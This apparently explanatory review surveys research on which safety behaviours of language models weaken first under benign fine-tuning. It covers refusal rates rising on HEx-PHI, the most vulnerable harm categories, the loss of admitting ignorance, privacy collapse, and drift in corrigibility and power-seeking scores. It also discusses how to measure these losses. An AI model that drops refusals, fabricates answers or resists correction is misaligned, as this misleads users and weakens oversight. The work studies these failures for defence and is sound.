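# Predicting which learned safety behaviours will be forgotten first under downstream fine-tuning

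## What does it mean to predict which safety behaviours go first?

Before a company releases a language model, it usually trains the model to behave safely, such as by refusing requests for bomb-making instructions, avoiding stereotypes, and admitting when it does not know an answer. Researchers call these learned patterns safety behaviours. Training the model further, even on something as harmless as customer emails, may weaken them, and some weaken far more than others. A developer who knew in advance which behaviours would weaken first could test those first, or reinforce them before the new training began.

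### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The model learns grammar and facts, including much about chemistry, but predicting text is a different goal from being helpful and harmless, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues noted in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). In alignment training, developers make the model more helpful and harmless by showing it examples of good answers, including refusals, or by adjusting it towards the answers that human judges prefer. Downstream fine-tuning is any later training of the aligned model on a new task or domain, often by a customer or someone who has downloaded the weights.

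Two training methods recur in this research, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). SFT trains the model on prompts paired with answers and makes those answers more probable by minimising the sum of −log p(answer | prompt) over the examples. In RLVR, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for those that pass an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a maths problem matches the known solution. Developers also use both methods. The recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) starts with SFT, continues with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finishes with RLVR.

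LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for either method. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The underlying problem is much older than language models. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network 17 sums involving the number one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9. Once it got them all right, they trained it on the sums involving two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of the new training, to 1% five rounds later, and to zero by round 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting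 one also forget, but gradually. Ratcliff soon found the same abrupt loss in networks of other sizes and types, and the phenomenon became known as catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review, still concluded that artificial networks almost completely lack the human ability to learn one thing after another.

French attributes forgetting to the way a network stores everything it learns in one shared set of weights, so that changing them for one purpose disturbs the others. This sharing is also why the network generalises so well.

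A model with two weights, u and v, is enough to show how. Suppose it gives each request a refusal score, which we can read as the share of such requests it refuses. The weight u counts towards the score of every request, and v counts only when the request is harmful, so a harmful request scores u + v and a harmless one scores u. Alignment training here uses only harmful requests and aims for a score of 1. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Starting with both weights at zero, it raises them equally and settles at u = v = 0.5.

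The new task consists of harmless requests with a target score of 0. The squared error on this task is u², so gradient descent shrinks u. With a step size of 0.1, u goes from 0.5 to 0.4, then to 0.32, and eventually almost to 0, while v doesn't change. Harmful requests no longer appear in the training data, and their refusal score falls from 1 to 0.9 to 0.82 and ends up near 0.5, about half its original value.

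This forgetting was avoidable, because setting u = 0 and v = 1 would satisfy both tasks, and training on the two together would find that solution. But the error on the new task does not depend on v, so training on that task alone does not raise v. A second safety behaviour that relied on a third weight would be unaffected, which is how one behaviour can be lost before another.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) describes real fine-tuning as a sequence of two tasks, with safety alignment first and the customer's data second. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the error on the second. One of the remedies the paper tests compares the two tasks' gradients, which give the slope of each task's error with respect to every weight. If their dot product is negative, a small step that improves the new task makes the old one worse. In the two-weight example, the dot product is zero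 at the start, because a perfectly learned task has no slope, and falls to −0.16 after one step. Comparing slopes only at the starting point can therefore miss a behaviour that is about to degrade.

*Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks: Can it be predicted, can it be prevented?*, a workshop report by French, raised the question of prediction in the 1990s. French answered that forgetting is worst when the old and new material produce heavily overlapping activity inside the network and the network's output on the new material is badly wrong. Both conditions hold in the two-weight example, where harmful and harmless requests share u and the model begins the new task by refusing half of what it should answer.

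### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues studied the problem in two aligned chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned each model for one pass over either Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5, counting only the 5s as harmful. After Alpaca, the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly raised the rates somewhat less, to 23.9% and 12.1%. Safety also declined unevenly across categories of harm.

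Qi and colleagues suggested that either catastrophic forgetting of the alignment training or a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless could explain their finding, but they did not decide between the two. The finding has held up on newer models in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). In the latter, 84 of the 138 benign fine-tunes examined raised the harmful-answer rate by ten points or more, so the effect is not certain in any given case.

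### How much, which one, and when

Most of this research measures forgetting as a drop in score. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines it as accuracy on the old task before the new training minus accuracy afterwards, so a fall from 90% to 70% is 20 points of forgetting and a negative number means improvement. For a harmful-answer rate, where higher is worse, the subtraction is reversed. These scores only measure behaviour, and a model can still hold in its weights some of what it appears to have forgotten. For example, French describes older networks that scored zero on their first task and then relearned it very quickly.

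With that definition, "predicting forgetting" can still mean predicting at least three things: the total loss of safety, the order of loss (which behaviour will weaken most, or start to weaken earliest), and the timing (the training step at which a behaviour falls below some acceptable level). Papers often don't distinguish between these, and a method that works for one may be useless for another.

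The results of Ung and colleagues show that the total amount of forgetting and the order in which safety behaviours are forgotten can vary separately. They trained Llama 2 on a safety dataset and then on an ordinary question-answering one. The safety datasets were ToxiGenQA (labelling statements about social groups as toxic or not), BBQ (answering questions without falling back on stereotypes) and SaFeRDialogues (responding gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark). The new tasks were ARC, a set of school science questions, and two tests of common sense. The table gives forgetting in points, and the last column is the simple average of each row.

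| New task | ToxiGenQA | BBQ | SaFeRDialogues | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 6.87 | 43.45 | 3.21 | 17.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.98 | 46.85 | 0.84 | 17.2 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 38.05 | 13.52 | 4.36 | 18.6 |

Someone who forecast "about 18 points" every time would have done very well on the total. That forecast would not have revealed that BBQ suffers most from the first two tasks and ToxiGenQA from the third. (Each safety dataset went into its own copy of the model, so these are not three behaviours competing inside one network, but the arithmetic would be the same if they were.)

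*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows that averages can also hide damage to a small group of prompts. A fine-tuned model can stay within a limit on average safety loss while its safety on those prompts degrades badly, because many easy prompts offset the loss. Improvements can offset losses too. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models before and after SFT on 15 measures each, and found that 28 of the 60 scores improved and 30 worsened. A prediction of roughly no net change could have been correct and still missed single shifts as large as 26 points.

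The behaviour that declines earliest need not be the one that declines most. Elcock and colleagues tested their models repeatedly during training and found that, under SFT, some behaviours dropped early and then partly recovered, as sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence) did in one example. Other behaviours kept getting worse. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model training on maths had lost 7.39 points of instruction-following at the first check and 11.83 by the end. The behaviour that "goes first" could therefore differ between the first check and the last. The number of steps before a behaviour declines also depends on settings that may barely affect the outcome. In the two-weight example, halving the step size roughly doubles the number of steps refusal takes to fall to any given level, but refusal still ends up at 0.5.

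### Prediction and diagnosis

A prediction here uses only information available before fine-tuning changes any weights. This includes the aligned model and its test scores, the pretraining text if the developer has published it, the new dataset, and the planned training method and settings. It also includes the gradient of the new data at the starting weights, since computing it doesn't update the model. A prediction can also use a formula fitted to past fine-tuning runs, as long as the fit excluded the run being predicted.

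Curvature, as Ung and colleagues measure it, meets this standard because they calculate it after training on the first task and before training on the second. It describes how sharply error on the first task rises as the weights move away from where training on that task left them. Meeting the standard does not show that curvature predicts forgetting well.

Many of the closest correlations in this field involve measurements that can be made only after fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the aligned model's internal activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last position before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank as harmful answers became more common. This may explain a good deal about what went wrong, but anyone able to take the measurement already has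 the fine-tuned model and could ask it some harmful questions instead. Elcock and colleagues found internal changes that track behaviour, but these also can't be measured until the model has been fine-tuned.

Signals read early in a run fall in between. In a subset of the runs that Cao and colleagues followed, the gap had shrunk to half its original size after 25 of 200 steps, when the harmful-answer rate had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. Such an early warning could let a developer stop in time, but it is not a forecast made in advance. The figures also come only from runs that ended with weaker refusal, so we can't tell from them how often the same early drop would be a false alarm.

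### Scoring a predicted order

A forecast of the total can be marked by its error in points. An order needs another kind of score, and the natural one is Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of behaviours. The pair is concordant if both rankings put the same member ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and n behaviours, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric* gives the formula

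τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where the denominator is the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, exactly reversed ones score −1, and unrelated ones average 0.

Suppose a method predicts that refusal will lose most, followed by admitting ignorance, avoiding stereotypes and avoiding toxic language. After fine-tuning, refusal has lost 12 points, admitting ignorance 20, avoiding stereotypes 5 and avoiding toxic language 1. The method ordered five of the six pairs of behaviours correctly and one incorrectly, since admitting ignorance lost more than refusal, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau would be the same if the losses were ten times smaller, because it depends only on their order.

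That 0.67 is weaker evidence than it looks. The one mistake is at the top of the list, so the method wrongly predicted which behaviour goes first. Four behaviours have only 24 possible orders, and four of those would score 0.67 or better, so a random guess does at least as well one time in six. It would even get a perfect score one time in 24. Studies that rank only a few behaviours need to repeat the success on other models or fine-tuning tasks before it is strong evidence that the method works.

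Ung and colleagues had more items to rank, because ToxiGenQA covers 13 demographic groups, which make 78 pairs. They ranked the groups by how much accuracy each lost after fine-tuning on a new task, then compared the rankings from different tasks using tau-b, a version of tau that corrects for ties. Between ARC and CommonsenseQA, tau-b was 0.69, which without ties would mean that about 66 pairs agreed and 12 did not. Between ARC and CommonsenseQA 2.0 it was 0.46, although the overall loss on ToxiGenQA was 6.87 points after ARC and 38.05 after CommonsenseQA 2.0. The ARC ranking would have carried over moderately well to a fine-tune that did more than five times the damage, but it could not have predicted the size of that damage.

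## Which safety behaviours have been seen to weaken first?

To find which safety behaviours weaken first, researchers have compared kinds of behaviour (such as refusing harmful requests and admitting ignorance), categories of harmful request, and the social groups that a bias test covers. The order of weakening has been fairly consistent between social groups within one test, but between kinds of behaviour it changes a good deal with the fine-tuning task.

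### Fifteen behaviours in four small models

Elcock and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned four aligned models, two Qwen and two Llama, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on maths problems and, in separate runs, on programming problems. They then tested 15 behaviours in six domains.

| Domain | Behaviours tested |
|---|---|
| Safety | Refusing harmful requests; still refusing when the request is disguised (a jailbreak) |
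| Factuality | Truthfulness; not making things up |
| Stance stability | Consistency of stated views; not being sycophantic |
| Social harm | Avoiding toxic language; avoiding bias and stereotypes |
| Controllability | Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown); self-awareness; power-seeking; survival instinct; preference for short-term reward; coordination with other AI systems |
| Instructability | Following instructions about format and content |

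Elcock and colleagues tested 15 behaviours in four models, giving 60 results, each averaged over the maths run and the programming run. Under SFT, the results moved by an average of 4.96 points, up or down. The researchers counted a behaviour as unchanged only if they could be statistically confident that it had moved by less than 5 points. By that standard, 32 results were unchanged, 18 had shifted and 10 were too uncertain to classify. The largest movements were in controllability and safety, and factuality was also often among the most affected domains.

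This ranking measures drift, meaning change in either direction, rather than loss. Nearly half of the SFT changes were improvements, the largest being 18.44 points, so a domain can rank first partly because a model got better at it. On the individual subtests that make up the behaviours, scores moved by an average of 8.76 points, with extremes of −67.6 and +42.6.

The controllability domain shows some of the largest shifts, but its scores are the weakest evidence of what a fine-tuned model would do. They record stated preferences. The model reads a question about, say, gaining influence or being shut down, with two possible answers labelled A and B, and the researchers check which answer it gives the higher probability. It never has an actual chance to seek power or resist shutdown. Fine-tuning on maths could also change how a model handles two-option questions in general, which might be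 enough to move several of the six scores. The direction of the corrigibility score is also puzzling, because Elcock and colleagues define corrigibility as accepting correction but list a lower acceptance rate as better.

Some behaviours weakened early under SFT and then partly recovered. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the first updates disturb weights that many behaviours share, while later updates are more specific to the task. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the models' internal activations kept moving away from those of the original model even while some scores recovered. They also doubt that stopping training early would help much, because substantial drift had often appeared by the time the model had learned the task.

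### The same tasks with other training methods

Elcock and colleagues repeated the experiment with RLVR and found much less drift, 1.53 points on average. Of the 60 results, 47 were unchanged, 10 were uncertain and three had shifted. All three shifts were in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which became better at refusing jailbreaks and less inclined to endorse stereotypes, but also answered more questions on a hallucination test and made more things up. Only the hallucination result was a clear loss, so there is hardly any order of forgetting to predict.

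They also tried an intermediate method, which adds a penalty to SFT for moving away from the original model. The training loss becomes

L = L_SFT + β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where KL divergence measures how far the new model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The results below come from the two 3-billion-parameter models and count 112 finer-grained scores.

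| β | Average drift (points) | Scores shifted | Scores unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

The penalty makes no distinction between good and bad changes, so it also took away some of the improvements that SFT had brought.

The gap between SFT and RLVR is large, but the training method was not the only difference between the runs. Elcock and colleagues matched the amount of training data, but the SFT runs had a learning rate two to four times higher and more than twice as many update steps (351 against 150 on maths, 420 against 200 on programming). The RLVR runs also included a small KL penalty. These differences could explain some of RLVR's advantage. Elcock and colleagues also did only one run for each combination of model, method and dataset. Their statistical tests account for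 the limited number of test questions but not for variation between random seeds, so a difference of a point or two between behaviours is not enough to rank them.

### Admitting ignorance and respecting privacy

The most complete recorded loss is of models' willingness to say "I don't know". In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on facts that were new to them. Two of the datasets contained invented facts, and a third contained questions about news from the first half of 2025, after the models' training data ended. Both models could admit ignorance before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the researchers asked them unanswerable questions unrelated to the new facts, and human judges decided whether each reply properly admitted ignorance.

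After full fine-tuning, the share that did so was zero for both models on all three datasets. LoRA left between 0% and 15.2%. Replay, which mixes examples of the old behaviour into training, preserved much more, between 48.7% and 80.6%. In one example, Shen and colleagues asked Llama whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on 21 April 2025 (Pope Francis's). The original model said it was not aware of any such announcement, but the LoRA version answered "Ringo Starr's".

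These conditions were demanding because the models trained until they could reproduce the new facts almost perfectly, and every training question had an answer. A model could fit that data well by learning that all questions have answers, which directly conflicts with admitting ignorance. Shen and colleagues didn't measure refusal of harmful requests in the same models, so their results don't show which of the two behaviours weakens first. They do show that a model can completely stop admitting ignorance even when it is only learning news.

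*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) compares two behaviours in the same models. The researchers studied contextual privacy, the ability to judge when sharing personal information is appropriate. For instance, an assistant that can read someone's medical records should not mention them in an email to that person's employer. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, on 3,000 examples of either empathetic conversation or customer support. They then gave the models 493 scenarios that called for discretion.

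Accuracy on these scenarios fell by 17% to 24% relative to its original value. The same fine-tuned models changed by at most 2% on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model goes along with plainly malicious tasks, so checking only for harmful compliance would have missed the decline. Fine-tuning on school maths problems instead reduced privacy performance by only 1.7%.

In these models, privacy clearly weakened before refusal, but only after some kinds of training. Goel and colleagues supported this with a controlled experiment that kept the prompts the same and changed only how the assistant behaved. In one set of answers, the assistant asked permission before looking through the user's emails and files, while in the other it used whatever it could find. Training on the second set cut privacy accuracy by 70.2% on average across the models they tested, while training on the first cut it by less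 than 1.5%.

### Categories of harmful request

A model may keep refusing one sort of request after it has begun to comply with another. The 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote, now known as HEx-PHI, fall into 11 categories of 30, including physical harm, adult content and tailored financial advice. Malware, economic harm, fraud and deception, and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than the other seven categories. This held for both benign fine-tunes of GPT-3.5 Turbo and all three of Llama-2-7b-Chat, including one on conversations about images.

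Qi and colleagues argue that the pattern is too regular to be noise. A single run could produce such a pattern by chance. If a model answers 32% of a category's requests harmfully, a sample of 30 prompts could easily give a figure anywhere from 15% to 49%. Five runs with the same result are much better evidence, but all five used the same 30 prompts per category, so they don't show whether refusals of malware requests are fragile in general or only for these 30 prompts.

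Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, found part of the same pattern in newer models. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on step-by-step reasoning and on conversations between doctors and patients. In Llama-3, harmful answers increased in every category, and most in malware, fraud and political campaigning, which are three of Qi and colleagues' four. Three categories picked at random from the 11 would all be among those four about one time in 41. In Qwen2.5, fraud and political campaigning also accounted for many of the harmful answers, although that model gave harmful answers in more categories before fine-tuning. Both studies used the HEx-PHI prompts, so the newer results extend the pattern to other models but not to other requests. Farn and colleagues used an automatic classifier to judge the answers,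 and Qi and colleagues used GPT-4. Either judge could be harsher on some categories than on others.

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences between categories. The developers' safety data may have covered some harms more thoroughly than others, or the imbalance may come from the pretraining text. They tested neither explanation, and outsiders cannot test them for GPT-3.5 Turbo because OpenAI has not published the data. Farn and colleagues suggest only that some categories may be vulnerable regardless of the model or task.

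Their results hint at a simpler predictor, which is whether a model already gives some harmful answers in a category before fine-tuning. Developers could check this easily. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 gave harmful answers in only three categories: malware, political campaigning and privacy violation. The first two were later among the categories where harmful answers increased most. The predictor is imperfect, because privacy violation was not among those categories, while fraud was, despite starting with no harmful answers. The starting list also depends on very few prompts, since only about four of 330 answers (1.22%) were harmful. It is also possible that requests for campaign material look more like ordinary writing tasks than most harmful requests do, so that training a model to help with ordinary writing makes it more willing to write campaign material, but neither team tested this.

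### Safety tasks that share an answer format with the new task

Ung and colleagues found the clearest reversal of order. Fine-tuning on ARC or CommonsenseQA reduced accuracy most on BBQ, whereas fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA 2.0 reduced it most on ToxiGenQA. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 without chat training, because a chat model's refusals would have interfered with the measurements, and averaged three runs with different random seeds. The table below shows the remaining accuracy and the form of answer each task requires.

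| | ToxiGenQA ("toxic" or "not toxic") | BBQ (letter A to C) | SaFeRDialogues (free text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new task | 91.16 | 98.01 | 97.46 |
| After ARC (letter A to D) | 84.29 | 54.56 | 94.25 |
| After CommonsenseQA (letter A to E) | 87.18 | 51.16 | 96.62 |
| After CommonsenseQA 2.0 ("yes" or "no") | 53.11 | 84.49 | 93.10 |

In each row, performance fell most on the safety task whose answers look most like the new task's. Answers in BBQ, ARC and CommonsenseQA all consist of "The best answer is" followed by a letter. Answers in ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0 are both one of two labels, and after fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA 2.0, the model's accuracy on ToxiGenQA was close to chance (50%). Performance on SaFeRDialogues, which has no fixed format, fell least in every row.

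Ung and colleagues also trained in the opposite order, with the ordinary task first and the safety task second. All nine pairings then showed less forgetting, and the average loss on the first task was 3.8 points instead of 17.9. They suggest that a shared question-and-answer format may have helped the model keep its earlier skill, but here too forgetting was greatest when the formats matched. ARC and CommonsenseQA lost most after training on BBQ (1.02 and 16.87 points), and CommonsenseQA 2.0 lost most after ToxiGenQA (9.29 points), although the loss on ARC is too small to mean much. French's account of forgetting would predict this pattern, because tasks with similar inputs and outputs produce more overlapping activity in the network.

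Besides format, another possible cause is that the models stopped choosing "Can't answer". That is the right choice for BBQ's ambiguous questions, such as whether rich or poor people in a neighbourhood use drugs when the text gives no clue, but ARC and CommonsenseQA questions always have an answer. If half of the BBQ test is ambiguous, as half of the training set was, a model that never chose "Can't answer" but got everything else right would score 50%, close to the 54.56% and 51.16% in the table. Ung and colleagues report that their models did well on the clear questions and much worse on the ambiguous ones. What looks like a return of prejudice may therefore largely be the loss that Shen and colleagues found, in which a model no longer indicates when a question can't be answered. The lettered format would still matter, because it causes the habit of always choosing a definite answer to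 transfer from the new task to the old one.

The low loss on SaFeRDialogues has a competing explanation too. A toxicity classifier marked the replies, and a reply can be free of toxic language without being a graceful response to criticism. Ung and colleagues themselves think that the scoring method, along with the free-text format, may account for the result. (They also found that the loss surface was less steeply curved after training on this dataset.)

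Researchers could easily separate these causes by rewriting ARC as yes-or-no statements and ToxiGenQA as lettered choices, then checking whether the damage depends on format or subject. They could also add a "Can't answer" option to ARC and make it correct some of the time. For now, shared format is the best simple explanation of the swap, but the evidence comes from six datasets and one model.

### Which social groups lose most

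Ung and colleagues found a more consistent order within one dataset, ToxiGenQA. Accuracy on statements about Muslims fell most after all three new tasks, and statements about Jewish and Native American people were always among the five worst affected of the 13 groups. The gap between the worst-affected group and the average reached 10.09 points after CommonsenseQA 2.0, where the average loss was 38.05 points and the worst-affected group lost about 48.

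BBQ divides its questions into nine categories of bias. Age and disability stayed among the four worst affected, and religion and socioeconomic status among the four least affected. Kendall's tau between the ARC and CommonsenseQA 2.0 rankings was 0.72, so if there were no ties, 31 of the 36 pairs of categories were in the same order in both. The same two tasks gave different results for whether BBQ or ToxiGenQA would suffer more. Together with the 0.69 and 0.46 for ToxiGenQA, this covers three of six possible comparisons. Ung and colleagues saw somewhat more variation overall in BBQ's rankings than in ToxiGenQA's.

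With a tau of 0.46 to 0.72, the ranking from one fine-tune would be useful for predicting the ranking from another. However, for a given dataset, every fine-tune started from the same base model and safety training. The order may reflect which groups that model had learned least securely, or which groups have harder test questions. It may not hold for a model from another developer.

### Does the order carry over to other models and tasks?

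The largest study of this question, *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, offers little support for a consistent pattern across studies. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four aligned models on two popular datasets of ordinary conversations, using LoRA and three other methods that train only a small number of parameters. They tested the 235 resulting versions on 11 categories of harm and the nine BBQ categories. The harms most sensitive to fine-tuning included child abuse and adult content, neither of which is among Qi and colleagues' four. Within BBQ, sexual orientation and nationality stood out, whereas Ung and colleagues had found age and disability. Improvements in safety did not reliably bring improvements in fairness, so even a correct forecast for refusal would be little help in predicting bias.

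The starting model made a large difference. Under the same fine-tuning settings, Taraghi and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B was comparatively stable, Gemma-7B showed the steepest decline in safety, Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly and Mistral-7B varied most. But Llama models are not always more robust than Gemma models. When Farn and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on medical conversations, its harmful-answer rate on HEx-PHI rose from 1.22% to 38.85%. The smaller Gemma-2-2B stayed at or below 5.76% after ordinary SFT on each of their four tasks.

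Studies disagree about how much the new task matters. Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned another 96 models on code and found no significant difference in safety from matched models trained on conversation, and only limited differences in fairness. However, they compared only overall scores for two broad types of data. Other experiments looked at particular behaviours and found that which behaviour weakened depended on the task. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a study of how to choose fine-tuning data, training on code made models more prone to stereotypes under all the existing selection methods. Training on medical questions lowered truthfulness under all of those methods, but lowered BBQ scores under only two. Goel and colleagues found that privacy collapsed after training on customer support data but not after training on maths.

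The order in which safety behaviours weaken therefore seems to depend on the combination of model, task and test, and a single list of fragile behaviours for all models would often be wrong. Admitting ignorance seems the strongest candidate for an early check regardless of the task. It vanished in Shen and colleagues' experiments, its loss may explain the collapse on BBQ, and a rise in made-up answers was the one clear deterioration under RLVR. But nobody has yet ranked it against refusal, privacy and bias in the same models across a wide range of new tasks.

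## How far can the measured order be trusted?

Every ranking in the previous section comes from comparing test scores before and after fine-tuning. The order can depend on the scale researchers use to measure a loss, what they count as a failure, which judge marks the answers, and chance.

### The choice of scale

Suppose fine-tuning lowers behaviour A from 98% to 84% and behaviour B from 60% to 50%.

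| | Before | After | Points lost | Share of starting score lost | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 84% | 14 | 14.3% | 2.23 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 10 | 16.7% | 0.41 |

The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A falls from 49 successes per failure to 5.25, and B falls from 1.5 to 1. A has lost more in percentage points and in log-odds, but B has lost a larger share of its starting rate.

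Percentage points are the right scale for counting harm. If users make equally many requests of each kind, A now fails 14 more times per 100 requests and B fails 10 more times. A developer deciding what to repair first would want these numbers, weighted by how common and how serious each kind of failure is.

Relative loss measures the share of a behaviour that has been lost. It suits scores where zero means that none of the behaviour remains, but many safety scores don't work that way. If B is measured by a two-choice test, guessing would score 50%, so B's drop to 50% means it has lost everything it had above chance. The order by relative loss also depends on whether researchers count successes or failures. A's failures rose eightfold, from 2% to 16%, while B's rose by a quarter, from 40% to 50%, so counting failures reverses the order.

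The log-odds ranking of A and B is the same whether researchers count successes or failures. Log-odds suit comparisons between behaviours with different starting levels, if we assume that fine-tuning pushes an underlying tendency up or down. B's fall of 0.41 would have taken A only from 98% to 97%. But log-odds magnify changes near 0% and 100%. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is 2.31 in log-odds, slightly more than A's fall, although it adds less than one failure per 100 requests.

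Psychologists have long had the same problem with human memory. Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, imagined two lumps of radioactive material, weighing 10 and 20 units, that decay at the same rate. After a day the larger has lost 12.6 units and the smaller 6.3, though both have lost 63%. Loftus proposed measuring how long each memory takes to fall from one given level to a lower one, because that time is the same on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Slamecka and McElree had concluded that people forget equally fast however well they first learned the material. By Loftus's method, their data showed that people forgot better-learned material more slowly.

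Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues (2022) take the other side of this dispute in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*. In *To-be-forgotten information shows more relative forgetting over time than to-be-remembered information*, the same experiments led to different conclusions depending on whether losses were analysed in absolute or relative terms.

Applying Loftus's method to fine-tuning would mean counting the training steps each behaviour takes to fall from, say, 90% to 80%. That requires several checkpoints and overlapping scores, so it could not settle the case of A and B.

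### Scores near 0% or 100%

*Measuring forgetting* (Elliott, Isaac and Muhlert, 2014), a review of human memory studies, warns that tests underestimate forgetting when scores are at the top or bottom of the range. Refusal usually starts at the top. Six of the eight aligned models that Cao and colleagues tested complied with at most 3.1% of harmful requests. At that level, the scores don't show how close a refusal is to failing, and it can weaken a good deal before the first failure appears. The behaviour that seems to be forgotten first may just have the hardest test prompts. At the bottom of the range, a behaviour that starts at 5% can fall by only five percentage points, even if it is lost completely.

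Ratios are unreliable near zero. One of those models complied with two of 288 requests (0.7%), so one more harmful answer would have raised its rate by half. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to control refusals, leaves out relative measures of variation for this reason.

Memory researchers sometimes equalise starting scores. In one experiment that Elliott and colleagues describe, patients with amnesia saw each picture for four or eight seconds and healthy people saw it for one, so that both groups began at the same level. Safety researchers could likewise choose prompts on which every behaviour starts at about 80%. They would need to calculate the "before" score from fresh answers, because the model may have passed some prompts by luck during selection, and later failures on those prompts would look like forgetting.

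### Incoherent answers and harmless compliance

A harmful-answer rate is hard to interpret if the fine-tuned model no longer gives proper answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five benign datasets. They used four LoRA settings, trained for five passes over the data, and tested the model after each pass on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections.

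Two of the datasets have very short answers, a single letter for ARC and "true" or "false" for BoolQ (questions about a passage). Models trained on these often answered safety prompts in the same format. One replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, labelled that reply unsafe, along with many single-letter replies. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored best on ARC had a harmful-answer rate of 35.76%, up from 6.80%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the classifier mistakes a lack of capability for a lack of safety.

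The error could also go the other way, because a toxicity classifier would rate a one-letter reply to criticism as harmless. If the models that Ung and colleagues trained on ARC learned to reply this way, that would help explain why their dialogue scores fell so little. Cao and colleagues avoided both errors by labelling incoherent text separately from refusal, compliance and deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative).

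Coherent answers can also be hard to score, because a model can comply with a request without doing harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard's harmfulness ratings with the results of a classifier that checks only whether an answer fulfils the request. They used models trained on Alpaca, which were unlikely to give incoherent answers. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, and in the smallest model compliance rose over the five training passes while harmfulness fell. The choice of prompts also affected the results. After training on maths, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on one collection of prompts and less safe on another.

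Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) give an example of harmless compliance in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use against a mother-in-law over her politics. Both responses counted as compliance, but one was a list of abuse that a toxicity classifier scored at 0.899 out of 1, while the other was a bland remark about the economy that scored 0.040.

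Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by accuracy on the new task, as a practitioner would, and always reporting the perplexity of the answers to safety prompts. Ranking the behaviours also requires an ordinary test in the same format as each safety test, to show whether a model has lost the safety behaviour or only some skill with the format.

### Errors by automatic judges

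Suppose a judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. A model whose true harmful-answer rate is p then gets a measured rate of

s × p + f × (1 − p)

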